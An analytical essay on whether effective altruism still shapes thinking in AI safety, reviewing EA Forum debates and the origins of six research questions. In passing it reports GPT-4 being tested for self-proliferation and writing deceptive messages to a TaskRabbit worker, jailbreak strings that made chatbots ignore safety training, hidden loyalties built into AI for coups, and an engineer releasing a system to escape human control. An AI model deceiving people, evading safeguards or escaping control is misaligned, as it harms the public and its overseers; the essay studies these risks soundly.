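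The political attacks of 2026 make self-description the hardest tie to measure. Pollsters sometimes handle a sensitive question by giving half the sample four harmless statements and the other half the same four plus the sensitive one, then asking each person only how many apply to them. If the averages are 1.9 and 2.1, about 20% of people accept the sensitive statement, and nobody has had to admit to it. But with 200 people in each half and typical variation in the answers, the margin of error would be about 20 percentage points, as large as the result. AI safety probably has too few people for this method, so the team would have to rely on anonymity and on questions about what people have done, which depend less on whether they accept the label.

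To learn whether effective altruists bring anything distinctive, the team would also need to ask machine learning researchers outside safety the questions on values, and to compare people with and without EA ties who do similar jobs. If safety researchers with no EA ties divided the budget the same way as effective altruists, those values would no longer set the movement apart within the field. If the answers differed, members might have learned to think that way from the movement, or it might have attracted people who already did.

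## The argument that effective altruists still think differently

No survey has compared how safety researchers with and without EA ties reason about the same problems, so the claim that effective altruists still think differently rests mostly on argument and personal impressions. Members of the movement made the fullest case for it on the EA Forum in September and October 2025. Some opponents believe the field has already learned what EA had to teach, some prefer the habits of an ordinary profession, and some accept that effective altruists think differently and find it dangerous.

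### Koehler's argument

Arden Koehler's case for continuing to teach EA ideas at 80,000 Hours has four steps. The first is that people can't reliably tell which attempts to make AGI go well are useful, or even which are harmless, so they have to keep questioning their plans. Koehler compares them to a start-up that is still testing its products, rather than a factory that only needs more workers. She accepts that some lines of work, such as the governance of AI chips, have become clearer. But other concerns, including the worry that a few people might use AI to seize power, had surfaced only recently when she wrote, and researchers were still working out what to do about them.

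Koehler next argues that the work calls for people who reason openly about right and wrong. Common sense grew out of familiar situations, so it gives little guidance on whether AI systems deserve rights or whether an American victory in the race to AGI would be good for the world. A moral community can also reward people who resist the AI industry's money and power. Koehler thinks people can behave well without discussing morality only where long experience has shaped their instincts, and nobody has experience of a world that AI has transformed.

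Third, she argues that EA supplies both qualities. Its aim of doing good effectively is abstract enough that members can always reconsider how to pursue it. She credits the movement with several moral innovations, including earning to give (taking a well-paid job in order to donate), concern for invertebrates, and work on s-risks (risks of suffering on an enormous scale). Finally, she compares EA with the alternatives and finds that none does as well. The table gives her ratings in words.

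| Community | Equips people to think flexibly | Explicitly moral | Morally innovative | Focused on AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective altruism | At least somewhat | Yes | Yes | Not specifically |
| Rationalists | Yes | Less so, as they care more about good reasoning than doing good | Yes | Yes |
| Professional AI safety | Doubtful | Doubtful, leaning towards no | No | Yes, mainly on misalignment and misuse |
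| School for Moral Ambition | Plausibly | Yes | Not yet | No |

The School for Moral Ambition is the writer Rutger Bregman's organisation for people who want to do more good with their careers. Koehler warned that she did not know the other communities well. She considered founding a new movement for AGI alone, but expected it to be slow and likely to fail.

The columns are qualities that effective altruists already admire in their own movement, so EA was likely to do well. If she had added technical skill or knowledge of how governments work, professional AI safety would probably have led. Her evidence that EA makes people flexible is thin. She observes that people who come through it seem to reason independently and that their projects vary a great deal. The movement also does not always help people resist money. Sam Bankman-Fried, for example, chose earning to give.

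Koehler also concedes that trying to bring EA's qualities into the AI safety community is a reasonable strategy. If that worked, the field could keep EA's habits of thought without needing the movement.

### MacAskill's third way

William MacAskill's *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* appeared two weeks later. It argues against two attitudes he had met among effective altruists. Some, especially people deep in AI safety, thought EA was a finished movement that had recognised the importance of AI about ten years before everyone else and could now fade away. Others wanted EA to return to global health, animal welfare and effective giving.

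MacAskill proposed that EA should instead take on the whole transition to a society with AGI, while keeping its existing causes. That would include the welfare of AI systems, the character that companies give them, AI's effect on what people believe, the concentration of power among a few people, and the governance of space. As rough proportions, he suggested that at least 30% of the movement's introductory teaching cover causes outside the usual list and that about half of its online debate concern the transition. About 15% of its members would work mainly on the newer causes at first, and 30% or more later. Because these areas have few jobs or mentors, he expected most people to build careers elsewhere and switch when the work was ready for them.

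He thinks the new causes suit what he calls the EA mindset. People who have it are ethically serious, ambitious and intent on finding the truth. They weigh problems by size, care about people everywhere, and will make personal sacrifices. They are also "high-decoupling", meaning they can judge an argument separately from the people who usually make it.

Toby Ord's reply uses this kind of reasoning. Suppose there is a 90% chance that AI takes over and, even if it doesn't, a 90% chance that humanity wastes most of the future's value. The chance of a future close to the best possible is then 10% of 10%, or 1%. Removing either danger would raise it to 10%. Halving both would raise it to 55% of 55%, or about 30%, and would probably be easier. The argument for reducing both is weaker if the later danger is smaller. With a 90% chance of takeover and a 50% loss afterwards, the future's expected value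 is 5% of what is possible. Ending the takeover risk would raise that to 50%, while halving both dangers would raise it to about 41%.

The percentages are illustrative, and the calculation assumes that avoiding a takeover would leave the later problems unsolved. A commenter called RobertM doubted that assumption. He expected superintelligence to take decisions out of human hands, for good or ill, so most of the causes on MacAskill's list would no longer matter once it arrived. If he is right, nearly everything depends on building a friendly superintelligence, and a safety researcher would miss little by never having considered the wider list.

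MacAskill's other main reason is that EA had become "intellectually adrift" and that new subjects would revive it. A commenter called cb suspected motivated reasoning, since this argument starts by asking how to fix the movement's troubles, when effective altruists are supposed to ask how to do good. David Moss observed that effective altruists now do relatively little work comparing causes, and MacAskill agreed that very few people were looking for new areas to work on. This is a problem for the claim that effective altruists think differently, because choosing between problems is the skill they most often cite as their own.

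### Whether effective altruists do better work

Two people made stronger claims in reply to Koehler. Eli Rose, who funds AI safety and EA projects at what was then Open Philanthropy, wrote that effective altruists in AI safety were still "person-for-person outperforming", for example in founding useful research agendas. He attributed this to their moral focus, flexibility, ambition and concern for truth. Caleb Parikh, who posted the list of thirteen people as calebp, went further and claimed that the vast majority of people doing the best work in AI safety are more or less effective altruists, though he admitted that this was harder to justify.

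MacAskill adds that people with the EA mindset tend to achieve far more than others even in ordinary AI safety work. Most of his examples were confidential, so he quoted Parikh's list instead. His essay thanks Koehler, Parikh and Rose for their help, so the four statements come from people who discuss these matters with one another and should not count as separate confirmations. Rose has an unusually good view because, as a grant-maker, he sees failed projects as well as famous ones, but he mostly sees people who apply to an EA-linked funder.

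Parikh's claim depends on how he defines effective altruists and the best work. He identifies effective altruists by their values, naming scope sensitivity, impartiality, altruism and a willingness to take strange ideas seriously, and he judges for himself which work is best. If he ranks work by how much it reduces the largest risks, and counts anyone who chooses work for that reason as an effective altruist, then the best researchers will nearly always be effective altruists by definition.

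The people on his list have very different relationships to the movement. Neel Nanda counts as an effective altruist even under a strict definition, since he says in *Neel Nanda's quick takes* that he still identifies as one and is not merely "EA adjacent". Eliezer Yudkowsky was working on dangerous AI years before EA had a name, and his writing later brought people into it, so counting him as a success for EA gets part of the influence backwards.

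People who have left are even harder to classify. One AI safety researcher explained on the EA Forum that she no longer identified with the movement because she rejects utilitarianism, longtermism, radical impartiality and moral realism, the view that moral truths exist regardless of what anyone thinks. She remains vegan, works on existential risk and is grateful for EA funding. She has EA ties through funding and past participation, but she doesn't meet the impartiality criterion on Parikh's list of values, though she probably meets the one on openness to strange ideas.

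A fairer test would define "effective altruist" before looking at anyone's achievements, and ask judges who don't know the researchers' ties to EA to rate the work. It would also include researchers who hold similar values but have never had contact with EA. If these researchers did as well as effective altruists, the values would matter and the movement would be only one place to find them.

### How much depends on who counts

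An invented example shows how fragile a claim like Rose's is. Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers, 300 of them influenced by EA. The field starts 20 new research programmes, each with one founder, and 12 of the founders are among the 300. Then 4% of the EA-influenced researchers have founded a programme, compared with 1.1% of the rest (8 of 700), a ratio of 3.5. Luck probably doesn't explain the gap, because 300 people with no special advantage would start 12 or more of the 20 programmes only about once in 200 times.

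Suppose six of the 12 founders had only attended a few talks, and a stricter analyst moves them to the other group. That leaves six founders among 294 people (2.04%) and 14 among 706 (1.98%), so reclassifying six people in a field of 1,000 lowers the ratio to about 1 and removes nearly all of the advantage. A looser analyst could instead decide that six of the other eight founders share EA's values and move them into the EA group. There would then be 18 founders among 306 people in that group and two among 694 in the other, a ratio of about 20.

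The same error can arise even if the analyst is unbiased. Founders are well known, so anyone can look up who paid for their training and which groups they joined, but the analyst has to rely on what ordinary researchers report. If half of 1,000 researchers have some EA tie but only 300 mention it, and founders are no different from the rest, ten of the 20 founders will turn out to have a tie. Dividing those ten by the 300 gives a founding rate of 3.3%, while dividing the other ten by the remaining 700 gives 1.4%. Effective altruists would appear more than twice as likely to become founders even though the true rates are equal.

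Even if the ratio is correct, it could have causes other than how effective altruists think. Many of them entered AI safety when it was small, so they have had more time to start programmes. They may also find it easier to raise money, because the field's largest charitable funder chooses its causes in a similar way. Comparing people who entered the field in the same year and had similar funding would account for some of these advantages.

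### Choosing people and changing them

If effective altruists still did better than others, the movement might have attracted able people without changing how they think. In a message that MacAskill posted, Bregman described EA as "a magnet" for the most morally serious and cleverest people. Attracting such people produces a selection effect, in which members differ from outsiders because of who joined.

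One reader of Koehler's memo distinguished three effects that EA publications might have: finding people who already like such ideas, connecting them in a useful network, and helping newcomers to that network learn its concepts quickly. The reader thought all three effects were large, but that teaching the concepts alone did little except for people already close to being effective altruists. Someone from 80,000 Hours replied that its material often does help such people along or make the concepts more popular.

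If EA mainly finds people, another organisation could do the same job with a good competition or fellowship. If most of the benefit comes from the network, its members could keep meeting under another name. AI safety would lose much by dropping EA's ideas from its courses only if the teaching changes people. An organiser with too many applicants for a course on EA could test whether it does by allocating places at random and comparing, some years later, which problems the two groups chose. Rose's impressions are not enough to separate these effects, and Parikh concedes that early EA may have attracted future leaders and since lost the ability to do so.

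Noah Birnbaum, another commenter, offered a reason to value EA members that doesn't depend on their thinking better than others. As AI safety becomes a route to status and power, people may join for those rewards without admitting it to themselves. Someone who spent years in EA beforehand, and showed a willingness to switch causes, has given some evidence of other motives. This evidence is strongest for people who joined when neither EA nor AI safety offered much of a career, and it will weaken as fewer such people remain.

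### Whether the movement has done its job

Many who see EA as a legacy movement are not hostile to it. They think it found the most important problem and that specialists can now work on solving it. Rose answers that this would be true only if people had already found every consideration and every kind of work worth doing, which he thinks is very unlikely because the transition will be so large and confusing. One of Koehler's readers thought people could do without EA only for a short time, because it took odd people to notice AI risk before it was well known, and somebody will soon have to choose between very different futures.

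Both replies give good reasons to expect more hard questions, but neither shows that effective altruists will be the ones to answer them. Benjamin M. pointed out in a reply to MacAskill that AI ethicists and others were already working on some of the supposedly new causes, such as AI's effect on democracy. Outsiders also doubt that EA has the right tools. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) write for AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that studies the social effects of automated systems. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, they take long-term risks seriously but regard longtermist abstractions as a distraction, and would rather settle who is accountable for the AI systems that people build and use.

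Claire Zabel, whose 2022 memo had urged recruiters to put less emphasis on EA, agreed with MacAskill that the change had since gone too far. She also thought that most of EA's leading thinkers still held its values and pursued its goals, but had concluded that promoting the movement was no longer the best way to achieve those goals. If she is right, EA appears to have been absorbed into the wider field partly because some effective altruists have stopped mentioning it. Few say so in public, so an outsider would struggle to check.

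Matt Reardon's essay *The soul of EA is in trouble* criticised people for disparaging the movement. They drop moral language to gain influence, which they intend to use later against the largest risks. He worried that they would become like idealistic politicians who compromise until they forget why they ran for office. He had met people who finished BlueDot's AI safety course apparently unaware that anyone worried about human extinction. He complained that the most digestible summary of risks on its reading list covered discrimination, copyright and faulty self-driving cars before anything he considered a real danger.

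Reardon illustrated the change with a partly fictional account of a retreat for what used to be a local EA group. Three or four of the about 25 people there were vegetarian or vegan, where he would once have expected 70%. A talk on earning to give drew polite nods and offended some listeners. He wants people in AI safety to keep comparing their work with factory farming or the deaths of children from disease, because having to explain why a project matters more than those problems makes it harder to rely on vague benefits.

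A reply to Reardon described three ways in which the drift might happen:

- People keep their original goal but never judge that the time has come to spend their influence.
- They change their values a little with every compromise, or hire colleagues who don't share the goal until it no longer guides the organisation.
- They go on seeking status, as most people do. Among effective altruists that had rewarded work on extinction, but in Washington it rewards something else.

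These are plausible mechanisms, but a fictional retreat can't show how common they are. The people at such an event may be newcomers who never held the old views, in which case nobody has drifted. Diet also reflects the movement's culture more than anyone's judgement about AI. Better evidence would come from comparing the projects organisations chose before and after they dropped the EA name. Reardon himself saw no crisis yet, and accepted that a group may have good reasons to avoid the label.

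### The case for ordinary professional habits

Koehler faults professional AI safety because its members concentrate on concrete work and seldom reconsider their aims from first principles. Others would call that a strength. A team that reconsidered its purpose every month would finish little, and outsiders can more easily check a narrow technical result than a theory about the whole future. An academic who commented as lilly was glad that more EA thinking now appears in journals and magazines instead of on the EA Forum, because editors and a wider public examine it more critically.

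The commenter cb believed that effective altruists overrate speculative, philosophical work because they enjoy it. At cb's university, the AI safety group had seemed more serious than the EA group, which tended to attract people who wanted to discuss ideas without acting on them. However, people with EA values had started the AI safety group, so EA deserves some credit for it. David Manheim thinks that a worldwide community built on trust and friendship is unhealthy, and that friendship has made its members less willing to oppose the AI companies where others in the community work. People in a profession also form friendships, but a profession can have rules on conflicts of interest.

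Professional standards help establish whether research is sound, but they do less to show whether it was worth doing, and here effective altruists have a more specific claim to make. A commenter called spra complained that many people compare causes, choose AI safety, and then stop comparing. The commenter's example was interpretability, which still receives a lot of money and effort at Google DeepMind and Anthropic despite serious doubts about how much it will reduce existential risk. In spra's view, even a crude ranking of research directions by scale, neglectedness and tractability would make the field much more effective.

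Far more conference papers concern interpretability than AI control, which supports part of this complaint. But Neel Nanda, who runs DeepMind's interpretability team, has EA values and did not reach the answer that spra expected. The movement's method seems to allow plenty of disagreement over what to fund.

### Whether the difference is dangerous

Some critics agree that effective altruists think differently but see this as a problem. Wei Dai, a former cryptography researcher, wrote in reply to MacAskill's essay that EA selects for unusually altruistic people, and that he takes such altruism as a sign of philosophical overconfidence. He exempted MacAskill, who has written about his own uncertainty. Overconfidence may do little harm in a charity that distributes bed nets, but the new causes depend on good philosophical judgement. Raymond D, who works on some of these causes, worried about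 consequentialism, the view that only outcomes make an act right or wrong. It encourages people to think about individuals and their welfare, and he thought they might miss how AI changes cultures or moves power into systems that nobody controls. He would not choose to double the number of people working on these causes if all the newcomers leaned consequentialist.

MacAskill answered that EA should not be the only community doing such work, but that almost nobody else was doing it, much as effective altruists and rationalists once did nearly all the work on alignment. That is a good defence while the field is nearly empty, but it weakens as other people arrive, because the first group will already have chosen the vocabulary and the problems.

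Dan Hendrycks, who runs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, makes a much graver charge in AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026). He criticises total utilitarianism, the view that people should maximise the sum of wellbeing across all sentient beings. If AI systems become sentient and can turn a given amount of energy into far more pleasure than humans can, this view implies that they should get nearly all resources. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom discussed such beings in a paper on digital minds and described a compromise that leaves humans 0.01% of resources. Hendrycks also recalls that Bostrom's institute sometimes separated "x-risk", the loss of all intelligent life that began on Earth, from "hx-risk", the loss of humans. A future in which happy machines outlived humanity would be a disaster only in the second sense.

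Hendrycks fears a conflict between guaranteeing human survival and keeping the best chance of enormous future wellbeing, though he allows that perhaps nobody at an AI company wants people to die out. If voters decided to keep AI permanently under human control, for example, a utilitarian engineer might regard that as a terrible loss and release a system able to overrule the voters. Hendrycks calls this an insider threat, and wants the government to block utilitarian influence inside the companies once AI can do more of their research.

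Hendrycks's evidence that such people are numerous is weak. He cites an estimate by Andrew Critch, a researcher at Berkeley, that about 10% of AI professionals accept human extinction because AI would be morally superior, but this is one person's estimate and covers AI professionals in general, not effective altruists. He also cites friendships and marriages linking Anthropic's leaders to the movement, which do not show what moral theory anyone holds. Some quotations are stronger evidence. Matthew Adelstein, a utilitarian writer who has worked at the think tank Forethought, argues openly for handing control to AI systems that reflect on philosophy. Tom Davidson, also of Forethought, wrote that a human takeover might be worse than an AI one, though Hendrycks notes that he was thinking of a single human ruler, not a democracy.

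Effective altruists took the article more seriously than they took the administration's insults. *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA’s*, a post on the EA Forum, praised it as well informed and urged members to prepare an answer. Commenters objected that Hendrycks rejects impartiality because he dislikes its conclusions. One wrote that slave owners would also have disliked them. Hendrycks prefers "eigenism", the theory that people should care about others in proportion to how closely connected they are. A commenter replied that many people feel closer to their own sex or race, so the theory might excuse sexism and racism.

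These objections to his philosophy are fair, but his political point can still hold. Even if impartiality is correct, a few employees would have no right to impose it on a public that disagrees. However, if the government removed utilitarians from AI companies, as he proposes, it would be punishing people for their opinions. It could instead forbid anyone, whatever their reasons, from releasing a system to escape human control, which is the act he fears.

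Hendrycks and Koehler nearly agree that effective altruists are unusual in treating it as an open question whether AI should someday take over or have rights. Koehler criticises professional AI safety for being uneasy with the question, while Hendrycks thinks that people who consider it open should not be building the systems. His article lends some support to the claim that effective altruists still think differently, particularly as he has no wish to credit the movement, but an author raising an alarm also has reason to make the danger look widespread.

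Williams, writing in the same magazine in November 2026, combines this fear with the complaint that EA is too close to the AI industry. Only the fear is about how effective altruists think, since close ties to AI companies would create a conflict of interest whatever they believed. Effective altruists disagree about handing the future to AI. MacAskill told Wei Dai that he favours slowing AI development, and especially pausing it when systems reach about human level. In April 2026 Michael Dickens asked him why preparing for such a pause, which would need an international agreement and some way to track AI chips, was not at least as high a priority as the causes on his list.

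## Histories of new research questions

If people shaped by EA contribute ideas that the rest of the field would not, some of the field's new questions should have started with them. William MacAskill thinks this has happened before. He attended the seminars for Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2012 and 2013 and expected little to come of them. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said he had been wrong, because that early work on misaligned AI had been enormously influential, and that "most people don't even realise where the ideas come from."

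Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, wrote about the alignment problem in *Science* half a century before EA had a name. His article, *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), describes a machine that plays a war game by rules that differ from what its country really wants. The machine might win on points while sacrificing the country's survival. A LessWrong user who later came across the article was struck by how much it overlapped with the forum's own discussions (*Norbert Wiener's Paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"*). But no research field grew out of Wiener's warning, whereas Bostrom's book helped to start one. A history of the field therefore has to look for both who first had an idea and who got people to work on it.

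### A rule for giving credit

An analyst has to set the rule for dating a question before seeing the evidence, because a starting date picked afterward can give almost anyone the credit. For each question, the analyst looks for the earliest text that raises it about machines and explains how the problem would arise or how to study it. The analyst then records the authors' public EA ties when they wrote it, who paid for the work, and when groups without such ties took up the question. Texts from before EA got its name count as non-EA even if, like Bostrom's, they later shaped the movement.

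The analyst also has to judge whether the idea would soon have appeared anyway. The best evidence that it would have is an unconnected group publishing much the same idea at about the same time.

The six questions below were chosen deliberately, not at random. People often credit EA circles with four of them: testing models for dangerous capabilities, the moral status of AI systems, a small group using AI to seize power, and the gradual loss of human influence without a takeover. The other two, safety cases and adversarial attacks, came from engineering and academic computer science and are included for comparison.

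### Testing models for dangerous capabilities

In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) proposed that developers test new models for abilities such as hacking, manipulating people and helping to build weapons, and use the results to decide whether to continue training them or release them. Ten of the 21 authors worked at Google DeepMind. Four other authors had funding ties to EA: Paul Christiano, Jade Leung and two researchers from the Centre for the Governance of AI. Yoshua Bengio was also an author.

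ARC Evals, the team that later became METR, tested GPT-4 and Claude before their wider release. Open Philanthropy had funded its parent organisation. The tests looked for self-proliferation, a model's ability to escape its developer's control, earn money and run copies of itself. In one test, the team had GPT-4 write deceptive messages to a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people for odd jobs.

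Terrorism researchers had tested language models for dangerous uses earlier. McGuffie and Newhouse (2020), in *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models*, examined how extremists might misuse GPT-3. According to OODA Loop's *GPT-3, Neural Language Models and The Risks of Radicalization*, their centre at the Middlebury Institute had studied the previous model, GPT-2, in 2019 and found that it could produce ideologically consistent extremist text. OpenAI gave the two researchers access to GPT-3 through a programme for academics. Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI ran until about then, but that is a remote tie to effective altruism for professional terrorism researchers, so by the rule they came first.

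Shevlane and colleagues also presented their proposal as an extension of existing practice. Researchers already tested models for racial and gender bias, false statements and toxic language, and people in AI ethics had developed many of those tests. The proposal covered much larger harms, such as tens of thousands of deaths, as well as situational awareness, a model's ability to tell whether someone is testing it.

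Security agencies would probably soon have asked on their own whether a chatbot could help with weapons or hacking. They had less reason to ask about self-proliferation, which mainly worries people who already suspect that a model might act against its makers. The British government took up both kinds of test within months, with help from Christiano and Leung. Its interest is therefore evidence that the idea spread, but not that officials would have reached it alone.

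### The moral status of AI systems

Writers and philosophers discussed what people might owe to machines long before EA existed. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot", a visitor from a humanitarian league wants to free the robots. In a 1964 philosophy journal article, Hilary Putnam argued that denying robots rights because of what their bodies are made of would be as silly as discriminating by skin colour. Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza defended rights for some possible AI systems in a 2015 article, also in a philosophy journal.

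EA-linked people turned AI welfare into a practical question for AI companies. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (Long, Sebo and colleagues, 2024) argued that some AI systems might realistically be conscious or strongly agentic in the near future, and that companies have a responsibility to respond now. According to Transformer's *It's time to take AI welfare seriously*, the report was a joint project of Eleos AI, a nonprofit, and a centre at New York University. Jeff Sebo had earlier published *Principles for AI Welfare Research* in a series on EA strategy, which ties him to EA through community participation. But David Chalmers and Jonathan Birch, philosophers already prominent for their work on consciousness, also co-wrote the report.

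Research on AI welfare grew quickly in 2025. MINT Lab's *AI Welfare* reports that Anthropic hired dedicated researchers, new organisations opened, and the Digital Sentience Consortium issued the field's first large call for funding applications. Longview Philanthropy, a funder with longstanding EA ties, is one of the consortium's backers.

The Center for Reducing Suffering's *The AI Welfare Question* describes the idea of moral duties to AI as having "remained fringe" for decades. That is a fair description of AI companies, but philosophers had treated the question as legitimate since at least Putnam's day. The companies would probably have had to face the question eventually, since chatbots talk fluently about their feelings and some users believe them. In 2022 Google fired the engineer Blake Lemoine after he publicly claimed its chatbot had become sentient. EA money and advocacy probably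 brought welfare research into companies sooner, though nobody can say by how many years.

### Using AI to seize power

In December 1948 a Dominican friar, Père Dubarle, reviewed Wiener's book *Cybernetics* in the French newspaper Le Monde. He imagined a governing machine that would collect data on production, markets and public opinion, and predict how people would behave. It would make the state the best-informed player in every contest, able to offer each opponent a choice between ruin and cooperation. Wiener quoted him at length in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950). Wiener thought such machines were far too crude to take control themselves, but he warned that "a human being or a block of human beings" might use them to control everyone else.

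Human Rights Watch, which has no known tie to effective altruism, added a military version in 2012, when it campaigned against fully autonomous weapons. It warned that a dictator with robot soldiers could attack his own people without fearing that his troops would turn on him.

Tom Davidson and two colleagues began from the same point in *AI-enabled coups* (April 2025). Today even dictators depend on others to fight and to run the government, and AI systems that outperform the best human experts could end that dependence. They added the heads of leading AI projects to the list of likely plotters, and argued that a coup could happen even in an established democracy. They also described how someone might build hidden loyalties into AI systems that a government later relies on.

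The EA ties here are strong because Davidson works at Forethought, where MacAskill is a senior research fellow. MacAskill's staff profile, *William MacAskill*, lists a January 2026 series on how several countries might build AGI together. He argues that a coalition of democracies is less likely to turn authoritarian than any single country.

Dubarle, Wiener and Human Rights Watch had already written about the surveillance state and the obedient army. The idea of a coup led from inside an AI company was newer, and it depended on believing that AI would soon surpass top experts. Effective altruists took that possibility seriously earlier than most political scientists did. Somebody else would probably have raised the idea of such a coup as AI companies became richer and began selling to armies, but perhaps several years later.

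### Losing influence gradually

The English writer Samuel Butler argued in "Darwin among the Machines", published in a Christchurch newspaper in June 1863, that machines were evolving much faster than living things and that people were becoming more subservient to them day by day. In his novel *Erewhon* (1872), as Wiener retold it, machines that cannot act for themselves conquer humanity by using people as their organs. Wiener called Butler's statements "incisive figures of speech" rather than science. E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops" (1909) describes people who rely on a machine for everything and eventually can no longer repair it.

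The modern argument developed both inside and outside EA. In 2002 Bostrom included the slow erosion of human values in his classification of existential risks. The economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz argued in 2018 that machines able to replace human workers might multiply until people could no longer afford necessities. In 2019 Christiano described a "slow-rolling catastrophe" in which AI systems get better at achieving whatever people can measure but neglect what people care about.

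*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) gave the first full philosophical defence of the view that AI could cause an existential catastrophe gradually. Kasirzadeh was a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh and the Alan Turing Institute, with no known EA tie. She argued that manipulation, cyberattacks, surveillance, economic disruption and rights violations could slowly weaken society until a shock causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. She wanted to bring together research on AI's existential risks and its ethical harms. She attributed their split partly to worldviews such as effective altruism and longtermism, which some people working on ethical harms see as problematic or irrelevant.

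A year later, *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gave the idea the name now used for it. Kulveit and his colleagues argued that economies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because they need human workers, taxpayers and participants. If AI replaces those people, the institutions have less reason to serve anyone, and people could lose control without any AI system plotting against humanity. Jan Kulveit had ties to EA through his earlier work at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute and through the community, where he helped to build the Czech EA organisation. The paper names no funder.

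Kulveit and colleagues quote Kasirzadeh and cover economics, history and sociology at some length, but they cite neither Butler nor Wiener, both of whom Kasirzadeh cites. A reader who learned the subject only from their paper would probably date the idea to 2002.

Other researchers took up gradual scenarios quickly. By August 2025, *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* had included gradual disempowerment among its pathways to catastrophe. Vredenburgh's *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, published in a philosophy journal the same year, drew heavily on Kasirzadeh's distinction. Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, examined both accounts in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026). He objected that they describe a society sliding towards disaster without meaningful opposition, whereas sociologists would expect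 conflict to change its course.

This is the clearest case of an idea that would have appeared without EA, because a philosopher outside EA published a version of it a year before the paper that made it famous. Her work was not wholly independent of EA, since she developed the idea as an alternative to the sudden catastrophes that Bostrom and Toby Ord had described.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. The operator has to make the argument, and a regulator can reject it. British nuclear regulators developed the approach in the decades after a reactor caught fire at Windscale in 1957. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, a public inquiry recommended that offshore oil companies adopt it too, and a 1992 law required them to.

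Engineers were also the first to apply safety cases to machine learning. In 2021, researchers at the University of York published a procedure for writing them for systems with machine learning components, such as self-driving cars. The Lloyd's Register Foundation, an engineering safety charity, supported the programme.

EA-linked researchers then extended safety cases to the most advanced general models. Marie Buhl and four colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI argued for this in 2024. In January 2025, staff of the UK's AI Security Institute and Redwood Research sketched a safety case for AI control, in which the developer argues that a model could not cause a disaster even if it were trying to. This was new because safety cases for systems such as oil platforms did not have to account for the system deceiving its inspectors. Engineers would probably have applied ordinary safety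 cases to chatbots without help, but alignment researchers were better prepared to write one for a system that might deceive them.

### Adversarial attacks

Research on adversarial attacks, or inputs designed to fool a model, goes back at least to 2004, when computer scientists at the University of Washington modelled spam filtering as a game between the filter and spammers who reworded their messages to get past it. In December 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues, most of them at Google or in universities, showed that changes too small for a person to notice could make a neural network misidentify an image. Their employers paid for the work, which had no evident connection to EA.

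In 2021 Open Philanthropy, a funder associated with effective altruism, made grants to university researchers working on robustness to adversarial attacks (inputs designed to make a model fail), including Aleksander Madry's group at MIT. The field was already large and would have kept growing without the grants. In 2023 researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the Center for AI Safety found strings of text that made several chatbots ignore their safety training. In October 2025 a team that included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind broke 12 published defences, most of them in over 90% of attempts.

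In this case, research from outside EA influenced EA-linked safety work. Researchers worried about spam and image recognition invented these attacks, and government testers now use them to check whether a model's safeguards hold.

### Comparing the six

The table gives the main dates. The third column lists work from people or funders with EA ties, sometimes together with people who have none.

| Question | Earliest substantial text | EA-linked work | Other work without known EA ties | Likely soon without EA? |
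|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | Middlebury Institute, 2019 | ARC Evals and Shevlane and colleagues, 2023 | British government, 2023, with EA-linked advisers | Yes for weapons and hacking, doubtful for self-proliferation |
| Moral status of AI | Putnam, 1964 | Long and colleagues, 2024 | Schwitzgebel and Garza, 2015 | Yes in philosophy, probably later in companies |
| Seizing power | Dubarle, 1948 | *AI-enabled coups*, 2025 | Human Rights Watch, 2012 | Probably, but later |
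| Gradual loss of influence | Butler, 1863 | Christiano, 2019, and Kulveit and colleagues, 2025 | Kasirzadeh, 2024 | Yes |
| Safety cases | British nuclear regulators, after 1957 | Buhl and colleagues, 2024 | University of York, 2021 | Already existed |
| Adversarial attacks | University of Washington, 2004 | Open Philanthropy grants, 2021 | Google and universities, 2013 | Already existed |

By the strict rule, EA came first on none of the six questions. This rule disadvantages any young movement, because it compares a group that began in 2011 with everyone who has written since 1863, and historians can find a forerunner for almost any idea. If credit goes to whoever turned an old worry into continuing research, EA-linked people deserve a good part of it for all four questions that people associate with them, though they usually shared the work with academics who had no known ties to the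 movement.

These six cases can't show what share of AI safety's research questions EA deserves credit for. Four were chosen because people credit EA with them and two because people don't, so a different choice of questions would change the proportions. Even if the six had been drawn at random and EA deserved credit for four, the 95% confidence interval for its share of all the field's questions would run from about 22% to 96%. Nobody has a full list of those questions to draw from.

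Histories like these also overrepresent people who write a lot in public. Forethought's website lists 14 pieces that MacAskill wrote or co-wrote between January and June 2026, and posts on the EA Forum and LessWrong are dated and searchable. An intelligence analyst with the same worries in 2015 may have recorded them in a classified memo, and an engineer may have mentioned them only in a meeting.

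Questions that led nowhere are also easy to miss. If effective altruists raised 50 new questions and four caught on, a history of only those four would make their judgement look much better than it was. An analyst could avoid this by recording predictions now and checking them later. For example, MacAskill expects AI rights and welfare to become a mainstream concern within five years, though he says almost nobody takes them seriously yet (Wiblin, 2026, *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*). The analyst could check his list of neglected areas in the same way, including the areas nobody takes up.

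Being the first to raise a question also does not mean answering it well. Wiener saw the alignment problem in 1960 but left no method for solving it. Researchers have studied adversarial attacks for more than twenty years, but attackers still get past most defences. Sociologists came late to gradual disempowerment, but Jedlička found a gap in the original work on it.
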